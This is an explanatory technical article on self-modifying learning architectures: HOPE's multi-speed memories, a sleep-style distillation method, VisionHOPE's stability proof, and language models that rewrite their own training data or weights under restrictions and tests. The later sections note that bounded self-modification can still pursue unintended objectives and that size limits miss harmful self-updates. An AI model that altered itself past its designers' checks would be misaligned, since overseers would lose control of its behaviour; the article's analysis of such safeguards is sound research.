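| Fast | 0.94 | −1.00 |
| Middle | 0.50 | −0.81 |
| Slow | 0 | −0.25 |

The fast block adapts to the first topic and then forgets almost all of it. The slow block has not yet updated when the first topic ends, and its only update mixes the two topics in proportion to their length. It stays closest to its starting point because it updates least often, so it mainly preserves knowledge acquired before the text.

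The designer chooses the loss $L$ to suit the task, and for language models it is usually next-token prediction. HOPE's fast memories generate their own targets, but the targets of the slower blocks come from the text. The slower blocks therefore need no labels, but they also learn to predict whatever text they receive, true or false.

### Who sets the initial states

The equations leave open where a block's initial weights come from and when the block returns to them. Behrouz and colleagues describe three variants:

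| Variant | Arrangement | Level that learns a block's initial state | Return to the initial state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | Chain | The next slower level | At the end of the next slower block's chunk |
| Sequential | Chain | The slowest level | None specified between chunks |
| Independent | Side by side, with combined outputs | The slowest level | None specified between chunks |

In the nested variant of the example, the fast block returns to its initial state every 2,048 tokens, after four updates. It then loses what it learned from those tokens, unless a slower block has learned it too or the middle level has used it to improve the fast block's initial state. In the sequential variant, the fast block can carry its weights past token 2,048, but later updates may overwrite them. The independent variant has the same initial states, but it gives every block the original input and combines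 their outputs, for example in a sum with learned weights.

Behrouz and colleagues expect the slower blocks to make forgetting partly reversible. If a fast block loses something that a slower one still holds, training the blocks' initial states together can restore it. This works only while the outer loop keeps training those initial states. If the loop stops at deployment, a reset restores only what the initial states held at the end of training.

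The same idea can lengthen the short memory of momentum. Behrouz and colleagues built M3, an optimizer with a second momentum term that collects gradients over many steps before each update. In image classification with models of 24 and 86 million parameters, M3 reached lower training and test loss than the common optimizers AdamW and Muon. But it was slower than Muon at training language models, and Behrouz and colleagues warn that it may be hard to scale.

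### How fast and slow blocks affect each other

Slow levels set the starting points of fast ones. Fast blocks also influence slow ones, because they change the model's errors and therefore the gradients that the slow blocks add up. If a fast block comes earlier in the chain, it also changes the slow block's input. The order of the blocks is not entirely clear, because *Nested Learning* numbers its levels with the slowest block first, while later work by the same group puts the fastest first.

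Suppose the output is the product of one slow weight, one fast weight and an input of 1. Both weights start at 1, the target is always 3, and the loss is half the squared error. The output is 1, so the error and the slow weight's gradient are both −2. After 512 tokens, the fast block updates its weight to 3, which makes the output correct and reduces the slow weight's gradient to zero. Over a chunk of 2,048 tokens, the slow weight's average gradient is therefore −0.5, a quarter of what it would have been without the fast block's update.

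With a learning rate of 1 on this average, the slow weight rises to 1.5. In the nested variant, the fast weight returns to 1 and the output falls to 1.5, so the model keeps only a quarter of its improvement. In the sequential variant, the fast weight stays at 3 and the output overshoots to 4.5 until the fast block corrects it. A fast block that adapts well can leave the slow block little to learn, so knowledge does not automatically move from fast to slow weights just because both minimize the same loss.

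### Tests in existing transformers

The slower blocks have the same form as a transformer's feedforward layers, so they can start with the weights of a pretrained model. Their internal learning rates then determine how far their weights move from those starting values. With learning rates near zero, the model behaves like the pretrained one.

Behrouz and colleagues converted two Llama-3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and continued their pretraining on 15 billion tokens. Because these models keep their ordinary attention layers, the continual-learning tests evaluate the continuum memory system but not HOPE's self-modifying memories.

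In the first tests, a model learned to sort short texts into a growing number of classes. The CLINC dataset has 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, Banking has 77 kinds of customer question, and DBpedia has 70 topics of Wikipedia articles. The adapted models were more accurate on all three than elastic weight consolidation and InCA, a method that gives a language model an external learner. They also did better than Llama-3 models that learned only from examples in their context, with no change to their weights. Behrouz and colleagues reported these results in charts, without exact figures.

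The comparison with in-context learning is the most informative, because those models had the same additional pretraining on 15 billion tokens but no change to their feedforward blocks. Behrouz and colleagues attribute HOPE's lead over the other two methods to knowledge transfer between levels. But these methods differ from HOPE in many ways, and no test removes only the transfer.

A second test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that the models had not seen in pretraining. The models learned each language from material in their context and translated phrases into English. When they learned only one language, the versions with slower memories did as well as in-context learning or better. When they learned both in sequence, the model with in-context learning alone fell almost to its level before reading the material. Each additional level of memory reduced this loss. With three additional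 levels, the model nearly matched in-context learning on one language at a time. This is the clearest evidence that several update frequencies help, although the sequence contained only two tasks.

### More levels, and slower ones

Behrouz and colleagues also varied the number of levels in tests with long documents. The models answered questions about research papers and about fictional patient records of 5,100 to 6,800 words, and they retrieved facts from texts with many similar entries. More levels gave better results, and every version did better than in-context learning alone.

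The effect of the slowest block's schedule is harder to interpret. Behrouz and colleagues report that performance falls as the lowest frequency rises, and explain that a block that changes more often is a less persistent memory. But they also recommend a "lowest frequency" of 2,000 over one of 512 because it is more efficient and performs almost as well. More frequent updates would take more compute, so these figures seem to be the number of tokens between updates. If so, a higher number means slower updates, and the results would suggest that a slower block performs slightly worse, which contradicts their explanation.

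Another experiment isolates the slower memories in models trained from scratch. Behrouz and colleagues compared a transformer with HOPE-Attention, which combines ordinary attention with the continuum memory system. In texts of 16,000 tokens, the models had to find hidden information:

| Hidden information | Transformer | HOPE-Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 79.8% | 100% |
| Number | 94.2% | 94.4% |
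| Long identifier | 40.8% | 42.4% |
| One of many keys | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| Answers to several queries | 29.8% | 30.6% |
| Several values for one key | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The large gain is on passkeys, which Titans can also retrieve without such slower memories. On the other five tasks, each tested at three text lengths, HOPE-Attention scored higher than attention alone in eight cases, lower in six and the same in one, and no difference exceeded 3.3 points. The slower memories therefore add little to attention when the whole text fits into the context.

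The slower memories may matter more for very long texts. On BABILong, which scatters facts through long documents and asks questions that require combining them, the full HOPE architecture still performed well at 10 million tokens. Titans was competitive up to about 1 million tokens and then declined quickly. GPT-4 failed at 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, but unlike the smaller models, it was not trained for the task. Without this training, HOPE's performance also dropped substantially. Behrouz and colleagues credit the slower memories for the result at 10 million tokens but do not report results at this length for a version without them.

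When Google announced HOPE, Behrouz and Mirrokni wrote that nested learning aims to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they write that forgetting "is not 'solved' in general" and call it a natural consequence of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to lose old information to make room for new.

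### Google's sleep framework

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on the continuum memory system, using it as the default building block and HOPE as the main architecture. Google Research presented the method in an October 2026 announcement, *The sleep framework*. The method alternates between a wake phase, in which the model reads new data, and a sleep phase, in which it works only with data it generates itself. A similarly titled paper, *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), describes a different method, which refines fast weights through repeated passes over a text before the text leaves the attention layers' memory.

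Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues note that HOPE's continuous updates only postpone forgetting, because they store new knowledge in the same limited number of weights. They add that forgetting can still occur when all the blocks update at once, as happens after token 8,192 in the example.

The sleep phase therefore copies knowledge from a faster block into the next slower one just before the faster block's scheduled update. It relies on distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). There are three steps:

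1. The model computes the faster block's next weights from the accumulated gradients but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights, called an expert, to the slower block. The teacher is the model in its current state. The student has the faster block's next weights and the new expert. Distillation changes only the expert and freezes everything else.
3. The model applies the faster block's update, activates the new expert and clears any experts that the faster block had received in earlier sleep phases.

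In the example schedule, the fast block transfers its knowledge to the middle block four times for every update the middle block makes to its own main weights. Each transfer goes into a new expert, so it does not overwrite the previous ones.

Training the expert maximizes the following quantity:

$$J = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\,r(y)\,] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\,D(\text{teacher}\,\Vert\,\text{student})\,]$$

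The student continues passages from teacher-generated texts, and $y$ is one such continuation. The term $D$ measures how much the two models' predictions for each token differ, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. The reward $r$ compares the student's continuation with the teacher's by averaging two scores. The first is 1 if a fixed reward model classifies the two as having the same meaning, and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of tokens that agree, based on the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, and it is 0 if the texts differ too much. For example, if two ten-token continuations have the same meaning but differ in two tokens, the scores are 1 and 0.8, so $r$ is 0.9.

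In the wake phase, the slower blocks learn to predict incoming text, but here the new expert learns to reproduce what the model would have output before the update. A fast block leaves a slow one with little to learn, and distillation addresses this problem because the student has to replace the old fast block's contribution. But the reward measures only agreement with the teacher, so distillation preserves the teacher's mistakes along with its knowledge.

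### Dreaming, and how much each part contributes

After consolidation, the model enters a stage called dreaming, in which it writes synthetic training examples for a task. It also activates randomly chosen experts as it writes, to add variety. It selects examples that produce large gradients, along with a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of itself on each. The reward for an example is 1 if the copy then does better on the task and 0 otherwise. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues describe this as self-improvement without human supervision, but the reward depends on a performance measure from outside the model.

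One experiment tested whether models could answer questions about passages they had studied but could no longer see. The table shows accuracy after learning from one passage and from 200 passages. SEAL is an earlier method in which a model learns to write its own training data.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, transformer with two memory levels | 48.1% | 44.3% |
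| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Removing dreaming from the four-level version lowers scores by 10 to 13 points, whereas increasing the memory levels from two to four adds only 0.8 and 1.9 points. In this test, most of the benefit comes from the synthetic training data.

Consolidation alone also improved mathematical reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, it raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters from 73.8% to 79.2%. A method that distills a model into itself without adding weights reached 76.6%. When Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues removed the additional weights from their own method, it scored 78.2%, a drop of one point, or less than a third of a problem on average.

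On a test of eight abstract visual puzzles with five attempts each, the full method succeeded in 80% of attempts and SEAL in 72.5%. If both figures are based on 40 attempts, the difference is only three attempts.

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues repeated the classification and language tests of continual learning. Adding sleep to HOPE raised its classification accuracy, which suggests that distillation preserves more than HOPE's continuous updates do. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), describes the loss of performance on unfamiliar languages as close to zero, but the test again had only two languages. On BABILong, HOPE with sleep remains stable up to 10 million tokens. The researchers attribute this to sleep, but the original HOPE was already stable at that length without it, so the result does not show an additional benefit.

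The sleep method takes about four times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of training steps. But Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues report that fine-tuning needs 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same scores in mathematics.

The method also can't continue indefinitely, because it keeps adding weights. A block can clear its experts after passing their knowledge to a slower block, but the slowest block has nowhere to pass it, so its experts accumulate. In the example schedule, it would receive a new expert every 2,048 tokens, or 488 in a million tokens. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, an expert with an inner width of 64 has about 524,000 weights, so 488 of them would have about 256 million. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues suggest reserving weights for experts in advance and activating them when needed, and their experiments use five additional blocks of width 64.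 A model that keeps learning would eventually use up any fixed reserve, and the paper gives no rule for merging or discarding old experts.

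## VisionHOPE and the divergence of self-generated updates

HOPE's slower memories learn from external targets, such as the next token. Its fast memories compute their own targets, and in the earlier single-number example this made all of them grow by 20% in one write. In *VisionHOPE*, Siran Peng, Tianshuo Zhang and colleagues used this self-referential update in an image model. The model's calculations diverged early in training unless they limited the size of each write.

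### Five memories that read an image

VisionHOPE divides an image into small patches and turns each patch into a token. In the plain version, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 14 by 14 tokens. The model scans this grid four times, once in each direction along the rows and along the columns. Each scan has its own memories, which reset to their learned initial states for every new image. A chunk is one full row or column, so the memories use new keys, values and rates after every 14 tokens.

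Each set has five memories. The content, key and value memories are 16 by 16 matrices, and the learning-rate and retention memories are each a row of 16 numbers, so one set contains 800 numbers. (Retention is HOPE's forgetting factor, so a retention of 0.9 keeps 90% of the old memory.) The medium-sized plain model has 624 sets, or about half a million self-modifying numbers, and 22 million parameters in total.

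Peng and colleagues left HOPE's slower memories out of VisionHOPE. Those memories need a training target for each token, and a scan across an image has no obvious equivalent of the next word. VisionHOPE is therefore a test of the self-referential part of HOPE on its own, though with matrices in place of HOPE's two-layer networks.

### One transition for all five memories

Each memory's error is $M(k-v)$, so, as in the matrix version of HOPE's update, a token multiplies all the memories by the same matrix, here called the transition $T_t$. With $\delta_t = k_t - v_t$ for the gap between key and value, it has two parts:

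$$M^{i}_t = M^{i}_{t-1}T_t, \qquad T_t = \underbrace{\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top}}_{A_t}\;\underbrace{-\,\eta_t\,\delta_t k_t^{\top}}_{B_t}$$

The first part, $A_t$, keeps a share $\alpha_t$ of the old memory and removes some of what the memory stored at the key. The second part, $B_t$, which Peng and colleagues call the self-referential injection, writes the error.

In DeltaNet, the target comes from frozen weights, so it stays the same if the fast matrix doubles in size, and the next write pulls the matrix back. In VisionHOPE, a memory that doubles also doubles its own target. The appendix of *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* shows how much an outside target helps. For a DeltaNet memory $S$ in its steady state, it derives the bound

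$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert S\rVert_F^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}]\big)}$$

where $\lVert S\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how well the keys cover the direction they use least. If the keys have length 1 and spread evenly over 16 dimensions, $\lambda_{\min}$ is 1/16. With values of length 1, the average sum of squares is then at most 32, however long the sequence is. The same reasoning gives no ceiling for a self-generated target, because the target on the right-hand side would grow with the memory on the left.

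Peng and colleagues also derive a condition under which the transition must expand the memory in at least one direction:

$$\eta_t\,\lVert k_t\rVert\,\lVert k_t+\delta_t\rVert > 1+\alpha_t$$

We can see why by applying $T_t$ to a vector of length 1 that points along the key. The two writing terms together produce a vector of length $\eta_t\lVert k_t\rVert\lVert k_t+\delta_t\rVert$, and the retained part can cancel at most $\alpha_t$ of it. If more than 1 remains, the result is longer than the original vector. Memories can also grow when this condition does not hold. In the earlier example, the memory grew by 20% with a left side of only 0.2, because its value pointed the same way as its key and the write added to what the memory already held.

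### Divergence in three tokens

Suppose each memory is a single number. The key memory is 1, the value memory −1 and the content memory 1, and every input is 1. Retention stays at 0.9 and the step size at 1, and nothing scales the keys to length 1. For the first token, the key is 1, the value −1 and the gap between them 2. The transition is

$$0.9 - 1\cdot 1^2 - 1\cdot 2\cdot 1 = -2.1$$

All the memories change by this factor, including the two that produce the next key and value:

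| Token | Key | Value | Factor | Content memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| 2 | −2.1 | 2.1 | −12.33 | 25.9 |
| 3 | 25.9 | −25.9 | about −2,010 | about −52,000 |

The growth accelerates because the factor depends on the square of the key, and the key grows with the memory that produces it. A key that was too long also made errors grow in DeltaNet, but the key stayed the same.

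Scaling every key to length 1 prevented that growth in DeltaNet, but here it only slows the growth. With scaled keys, the three factors are −2.1, −3.2 and −7.8, and the content memory reaches −53. The value memory still grows, and nothing scales its output, so the gap between key and value widens with each token.

### The soft cap and the spectral clamp

VisionHOPE scales its keys and then applies two limits to the step size. The first, the soft cap, limits the injection:

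$$\eta^{\text{inj}}_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\lVert\delta_t\rVert}, \qquad \bar\eta_t = \eta^{\text{inj}}_t\Big(1-e^{-\eta_t/\eta^{\text{inj}}_t}\Big)$$

(The actual denominator includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) Here $\eta_t$ is the step that the learning-rate memory produces, and $\bar\eta_t$ is the step after the cap. Small steps stay almost unchanged, and larger ones approach the limit. With a limit of 0.05, for example, a step of 0.005 becomes 0.0048, 0.05 becomes 0.032, and 0.1 becomes 0.043.

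The second limit, the spectral clamp, cuts off any step above $2\alpha_t/\lVert k_t\rVert^2$. The model uses the smaller of $\bar\eta_t$ and this value.

For the first token of the example, the soft cap allows a step of at most $0.1/2 = 0.05$. The original step of 1 is so far above this limit that the capped step is 0.05 to eight decimal places. The spectral clamp would allow 1.8, so it changes nothing. The transition is now

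$$0.9 - 0.05 - 0.05\cdot 2 = 0.75$$

and the content memory shrinks from 1 to 0.75 where it would otherwise have jumped to −2.1.

The clamp matters when the key and value are nearly equal. Suppose both are 1 and retention is 0.1. The gap between them is zero, so the soft cap allows almost any step. A step of 2 would give a factor of $0.1 - 2 = -1.9$, and the memory would nearly double in magnitude. The clamp reduces the step to 0.2 and the factor to −0.1.

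### The non-expansion theorem

Peng and colleagues prove that no memory can grow under these two limits. For every memory and every token,

$$\lVert T_t\rVert_2 < 1, \qquad \lVert M^{i}_t\rVert_F \le \lVert M^{i}_{t-1}\rVert_F$$

The spectral norm $\lVert T\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix $T$ can lengthen a vector. The proof bounds the two parts of the transition separately.

1. The first part, $A_t$, multiplies any vector at right angles to the key by $\alpha_t$, and a vector along the key by $\alpha_t - \tilde\eta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2$, where $\tilde\eta_t$ is the step after both limits. The clamp keeps the second number between $-\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_t$, so $\lVert A_t\rVert_2 \le \alpha_t$.
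2. The second part, $B_t$, has a spectral norm of $\tilde\eta_t\lVert\delta_t\rVert\lVert k_t\rVert$. The key is no longer than 1 and the soft cap keeps the step below $(1-\alpha_t)/\lVert\delta_t\rVert$, so $\lVert B_t\rVert_2 < 1-\alpha_t$.
3. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so $\lVert T_t\rVert_2 < \alpha_t + (1-\alpha_t) = 1$.

The injection can therefore never add more than forgetting has removed. A similar argument covers chunks, in which the errors are computed from the memories at the start of the row or column. Within a chunk, every memory equals its starting value times a common matrix $G_t = G_{t-1}A_t + B_t$. If $G_{t-1}$ has a norm of at most 1, then $G_t$ has a norm of at most $\alpha_t + (1-\alpha_t) = 1$.

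The proof assumes only that the step is positive and that retention is at least 0 and below 1. The formulas that turn the memories' outputs into these quantities guarantee both conditions for any weights. The memories can influence the cap because they produce the retention and the gap it depends on, but no combination of outputs can violate the bound. To allow for rounding errors, the software sets both limits slightly lower than the theory requires.

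The theorem covers one image at a time. It limits each memory to the size of its initial state, but the outer loop can make that initial state larger during training.

### What the bound costs

The drawback is that the longer a memory keeps its contents, the less it may write. The table shows this tradeoff for a gap of length 2. It also gives the number of tokens after which the memory's response to a query orthogonal to all the new keys falls to half.

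| Retention | Largest allowed step | Tokens until the response halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 | 693 |

In VisionHOPE, the norm of a memory can also never rise before the image ends. DeltaNet, by contrast, can forget almost everything and then refill its matrix with new values from the input. If the single-number example continues with scaled keys and both limits, the content memory falls to 0.04 after ten tokens. This may do little harm, because images are short and every scan starts again from the learned initial state. A language model that applied the same rule to a text of a million tokens would need a retention extremely close to 1, and could then write hardly anything to its memory.

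A measurement of trained models suggests that the cap affects many writes. In one variant, Peng and colleagues replaced the soft cap with a hard cutoff at the same limit. On the test images, the learning-rate memory produced a step above the limit for 49.7% of tokens. The hard cutoff reduces all these steps to the limit, which erases the differences in their sizes.

### A memory cannot leave the range of its initial state

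Like the self-referential weight matrix of 2022, each memory always equals its initial state times another matrix. If the model updates its memories after every token, the output is therefore

$$y_t = M_0\,T_1T_2\cdots T_{t-1}\,q_t$$

Everything to the right of $M_0$ multiplies out to a single vector, so every output lies in the range of $M_0$, the set of vectors that the matrix can produce. For example, if the initial content memory $M_0$ has the rows $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the second number of every output is twice the first, whatever the image contains. The queries have length 1, so the theorem also limits the length of every output to at most the norm of $M_0$.

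The range of a single square matrix often excludes nothing, because a 16 by 16 matrix with independent rows can produce any vector of 16 numbers. The restriction has more effect on the five memories together. Stacked vertically, they form a matrix with 50 rows and 16 columns, so its rows satisfy at least 34 independent linear relations. The outer loop sets these relations, and self-modification preserves them because it only multiplies the matrix on the right. For example, if the retention row starts as half the learning-rate row, it remains half of it throughout the image.

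Peng and colleagues set the learning-rate and retention memories to zero before training, and a memory that starts at zero stays at zero throughout an image. At first, every token therefore has the same raw step of 0.017 and the same retention of 0.9. These rates can vary within an image only after the outer loop has moved the two initial states away from zero.

This argument need not hold for the original HOPE, whose memories have the form $M(x) = x + W_1\sigma(W_2x)$. The first term adds the input itself to the output, so the output can point in directions that $W_1$ cannot produce. The writes can also add new directions to the weights. Each gradient step changes $W_1$ by an outer product whose columns all point along the memory's error. The error is

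$$M(k)-M(v) = (k-v) + W_1\big(\sigma(W_2k)-\sigma(W_2v)\big)$$

and nothing confines $k - v$ to the range of $W_1$. The non-expansion proof doesn't carry over either, because no single matrix multiplies all the weights of such a memory. HOPE's nonlinear memories are more flexible for the same reason that they lack these guarantees.

### Ablations

Peng and colleagues tested the parts of the design by training versions of the medium-sized plain model on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measuring how often each version's top prediction was correct.

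| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 82.3% |
| Keys and values fixed within the image | 81.9% |
| Learning rate and retention fixed within the image | 82.0% |
| All four fixed within the image | 81.7% |
| No additional delta term in the update | 81.9% |
| No soft cap | Numerical failure |
| Hard cutoff instead of the soft cap | 81.8% |
| No spectral clamp | 82.3% |
| Smooth limit instead of the spectral clamp | 81.9% |

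In the fourth version, the content memory still changes, but the mappings that produce its keys, values and rates do not. The full model scores 0.6 points higher than this version, a difference of about 300 of the 50,000 test images. Peng and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varies between training runs. Two competing models of similar size also adapt a memory within each image but leave most of its update rule fixed. They reached 81.6% and 81.8%, about the same as VisionHOPE with all four quantities fixed.

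More frequent self-modification added little. A model that refreshed its keys, values and rates after every token scored 82.4%, while one that refreshed them after every row or column scored 82.3% and ran 2.86 times as fast. Scan direction mattered at least as much as self-modification, since a model with only one of the four scans scored 81.6%.

As with HOPE, no version keeps the adaptive keys and values while giving every memory an external target, so it is unclear whether self-generated targets are worth the instability they cause.

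Without the soft cap, the model's calculations diverged early in training, even though it still scaled its keys and had the spectral clamp. Scaling the keys and limiting the first part of the transition were evidently not enough, as in the single-number example. The hard cutoff also kept training stable, so the cap itself prevented the failure, and making it smooth improved accuracy.

In this experiment, the spectral clamp was active for only 0.0044% of tokens in the full model, so removing it had no measurable effect. The proof still requires the clamp because some combinations of retention, key and value would otherwise expand the memory.

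### A limit on size is not a limit on aims

Other designers have chosen a simpler limit. Rodríguez, Balderas and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoVAE-HOPE*, adapted HOPE to time series such as electricity use and traffic. They fix the retention at 0.99 and the learning rate at 0.01, and they cut off every fast weight below −5 or above 5. This guarantees that the weights stay bounded, but a bounded memory can still be useless. With the larger step size of the single-number example and unscaled keys, such a cutoff would stop the content memory at 5 after the second token. After that, it would jump between −5 and 5 with every token, whatever it had stored before. (With the learning rate of 0.01 that Rodríguez and colleagues use, the example never reaches the cutoff.)

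VisionHOPE's bound held in a network that rewrites its own keys, values and rates because people built the bound into a formula that the network cannot change. But it limits only the size of the weights. Reversing the sign of every number in an initial content memory would leave all the transitions unchanged, because the content memory does not help produce them. Every output of that memory would then point in the opposite direction, and the theorem would still hold. A numerically stable memory can therefore serve any objective, including one its designers did not intend.

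Experiments with another kind of feedback loop confirm that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) let language models continue training on their own output, so each update changed the model that wrote the next training passage. After about 128,000 tokens, the smallest model gave the correct next token in human-written books about a twentieth of the probability it gave when the researchers discarded the updates.

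The model's weights had moved by only 0.9% from their starting point. When a frozen copy wrote the training text, the weights moved by 1.4%, but 98% of the damage disappeared. When the model trained on human-written text, the weights moved by 1.8% and its predictions improved. A limit on total weight movement would therefore have stopped the useful updates before the harmful ones.

Luo and colleagues prevented most of the damage by testing each new set of weights on separate human-written text before keeping it. With this check, the two smaller models ended within 0.07 nats of the versions that discarded their updates, a difference of about 7% in the probability of the correct token. VisionHOPE has no comparable check while it reads an image, so any write that is small enough takes effect.

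## Language models that choose changes to weights and training rules

A language model can modify a network by proposing a change in words or code, applying it and testing the result. This is slower than the updates in a self-referential weight matrix or HOPE's memories, but people can read the change, and a change that fails the test can be rejected before anyone uses the new network.

Three systems give the model increasing freedom to change itself. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write the data and settings for its own fine-tuning. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Fan, He and colleagues let a model edit its weights directly with code. In *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), the company doubleAI describes experiments in which an agent inside a training run may alter the data, objective, update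 rule or architecture.

| System | What changes | What decides whether a change stays | Objective | Readable record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zweiger and colleagues | Small added weight matrices, through gradient descent | An outer reward, during training only | Correct answers on the task | Training text and settings |
| Fan and colleagues | Almost any weight, through code | The model, after seeing test results | Correct answers within a token limit | Code, test results and the model's replies |
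| doubleAI, language-model experiment | Architecture | The agent's ranking, then gradient descent | Training loss | Code of the new layers |

### Writing the training data

Zweiger and colleagues developed SEAL, which the sleep framework's tests used for comparison. In SEAL, a model writes a self-edit, a text that specifies how to fine-tune the model. For a new passage, the self-edit lists statements that follow from the passage. For a visual puzzle, it gives settings such as the learning rate, the number of training rounds and whether to rotate or flip the examples.

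Fine-tuning on a self-edit changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The updated model is then tested, and the self-edit receives a reward of 1 if it helped and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers three of ten questions about a passage, and three alternative self-edits raise this to four, six and five. In the experiments with passages, only the best self-edit receives the reward, so the outer loop trains the model to write self-edits more like the second one. Zweiger and colleagues collect new self-edits from the current model in each round because a self-edit that helped an earlier version may not help the current one.

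This training raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0% on questions about passages that the model could no longer see. The model's own training data also worked better than data written by the larger GPT-4.1. In the puzzle test, which used a model with 1 billion parameters, SEAL had a success rate of 72.5%. Without the outer training, only 20% of the self-edits led to a correct answer, and without changing its weights the model solved none of the puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with suitable fine-tuning, so these figures measure how well it chooses settings.

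The outer reward shapes how the model writes self-edits, but it does not screen them after training. In the puzzle test, 11 of the 40 self-edits led to a wrong answer, and the procedure applied them like the others. The model also controls only part of its update. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit broadly enough to include arbitrary code, but notes that SEAL and its own experiments keep the update operator fixed. A reader can inspect all the training text, but gradient descent determines what the weights retain from it.

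### Editing weights with code

Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 models of four sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, a Python session in which each could read and replace its own weights without gradient descent. The model first receives its graded answers to practice math problems. It can then run code up to 200 times and request up to 20 runs of the network, either to answer problems or to read its hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. The edits apply to a copy, so the model that reasons about them stays the same throughout the session.

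The session blocks gradients, optimizers and internet access. It also rejects edits that change the first or last parts of the network or that only multiply a whole matrix by a constant. The instructions forbid edits that make the model stop thinking early whatever the problem. The edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds, and the software reports the difference in accuracy with its standard error.

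One session of the 27-billion-parameter model shows the process from diagnosis to test:

1. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, 80.5% of the practice answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but too long.
2. It compared its hidden states in finished and unfinished answers and edited layers 56 and 48, late in the network, where the two differed strongly. Most tests showed lower accuracy, so it dropped these edits.
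3. It moved to layer 8 and calculated the direction $u$, of length 1, from the average state of 20 finished answers to that of 20 unfinished ones. It then changed the two matrices $W$ through which the layer writes its output:

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

4. It tested this edit three times, on 20, 30 and finally 39 problems, each set including the previous one. Accuracy rose by 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 points, and the model submitted the edit.

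The formula reduces the layer's output along $u$ by 5%. For example, if $u$ is $(1, 0)$, an output of $(2, 3)$ becomes $(1.9, 3)$.

Over all three tests, accuracy on the 39 problems rose from 22.4% to 29.6%. On 490 new problems, with eight answers each, it rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, which was barely statistically significant. Selection probably explains part of the difference, because the model had used the 39 problems to find the edit. The new test also allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, which left less to gain from shorter reasoning.

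### A check before submission

In a second series of sessions, the software tested each finished edit on 256 practice problems that the model could not read or use. The model saw the result and then chose to submit or withdraw the edit. In the first eight sessions, it ended three without an edit and withdrew two edits that had gained only 0.2 points in the check. It submitted the other three:

| Session | Edit | Change in the check | Change on 490 new problems |
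|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3 in 7 linear-attention layers | +2.5 points | +0.5 points |
| 2 | Five times one direction subtracted from the output of layer 63 | +6.6 points | +4.0 points |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | +2.5 points | +6.6 points |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are statistically significant, but the gain in session 1 is not. With the edit from session 8, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, so much of the improvement probably comes from the model finishing more answers.

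The same edit changed the update rule of the model's fast weights. The linear-attention layers of Qwen3.5 are Gated DeltaNet layers, whose forgetting factor is

$$\alpha_t = e^{-A\,\ln(1 + e^{a_t + b})}$$

where $a_t$ depends on the token, $A$ is a trained constant and $b$ is the time-step bias. Suppose $A$ is 1 and $a_t + b$ is −3. The factor is then 0.953, and without new writes the memory would fall to half in about 14 tokens. Raising $b$ by 0.5 lowers the factor to 0.924, and the memory would halve in about nine. A self-referential matrix can change the weights behind its rates at every token. Here, the language model changed them once, after an experiment, and they then stayed fixed.

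Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one without being compared with it, so the improvements did not build on one another. Fan and colleagues emphasize that the accuracy of the model in use rose and never fell over the eight sessions. This is weak evidence of continuing self-improvement, because three unrelated edits have a one-in-six chance of arriving in order of increasing accuracy.

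### Repairing a damaged copy

An edit may fail because the model is bad at editing or because no simple edit would help. To separate these explanations, Fan and colleagues created a fault that they knew an edit could fix. In a copy of the largest model, they replaced eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers that had 200 times the spread of the matrix's normal entries. They then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupt.

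It first suspected the earliest layers, and edits there failed. It then divided the largest weight in each output matrix by the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 for the damaged matrix and at most 162 for the others it checked. The model limited all weights in that matrix to 15 times the median, but it also applied the limit to 19 other matrices because it believed the damage was widespread. Fan and colleagues later tested the parts of the repair separately on 200 new problems:

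| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5% |
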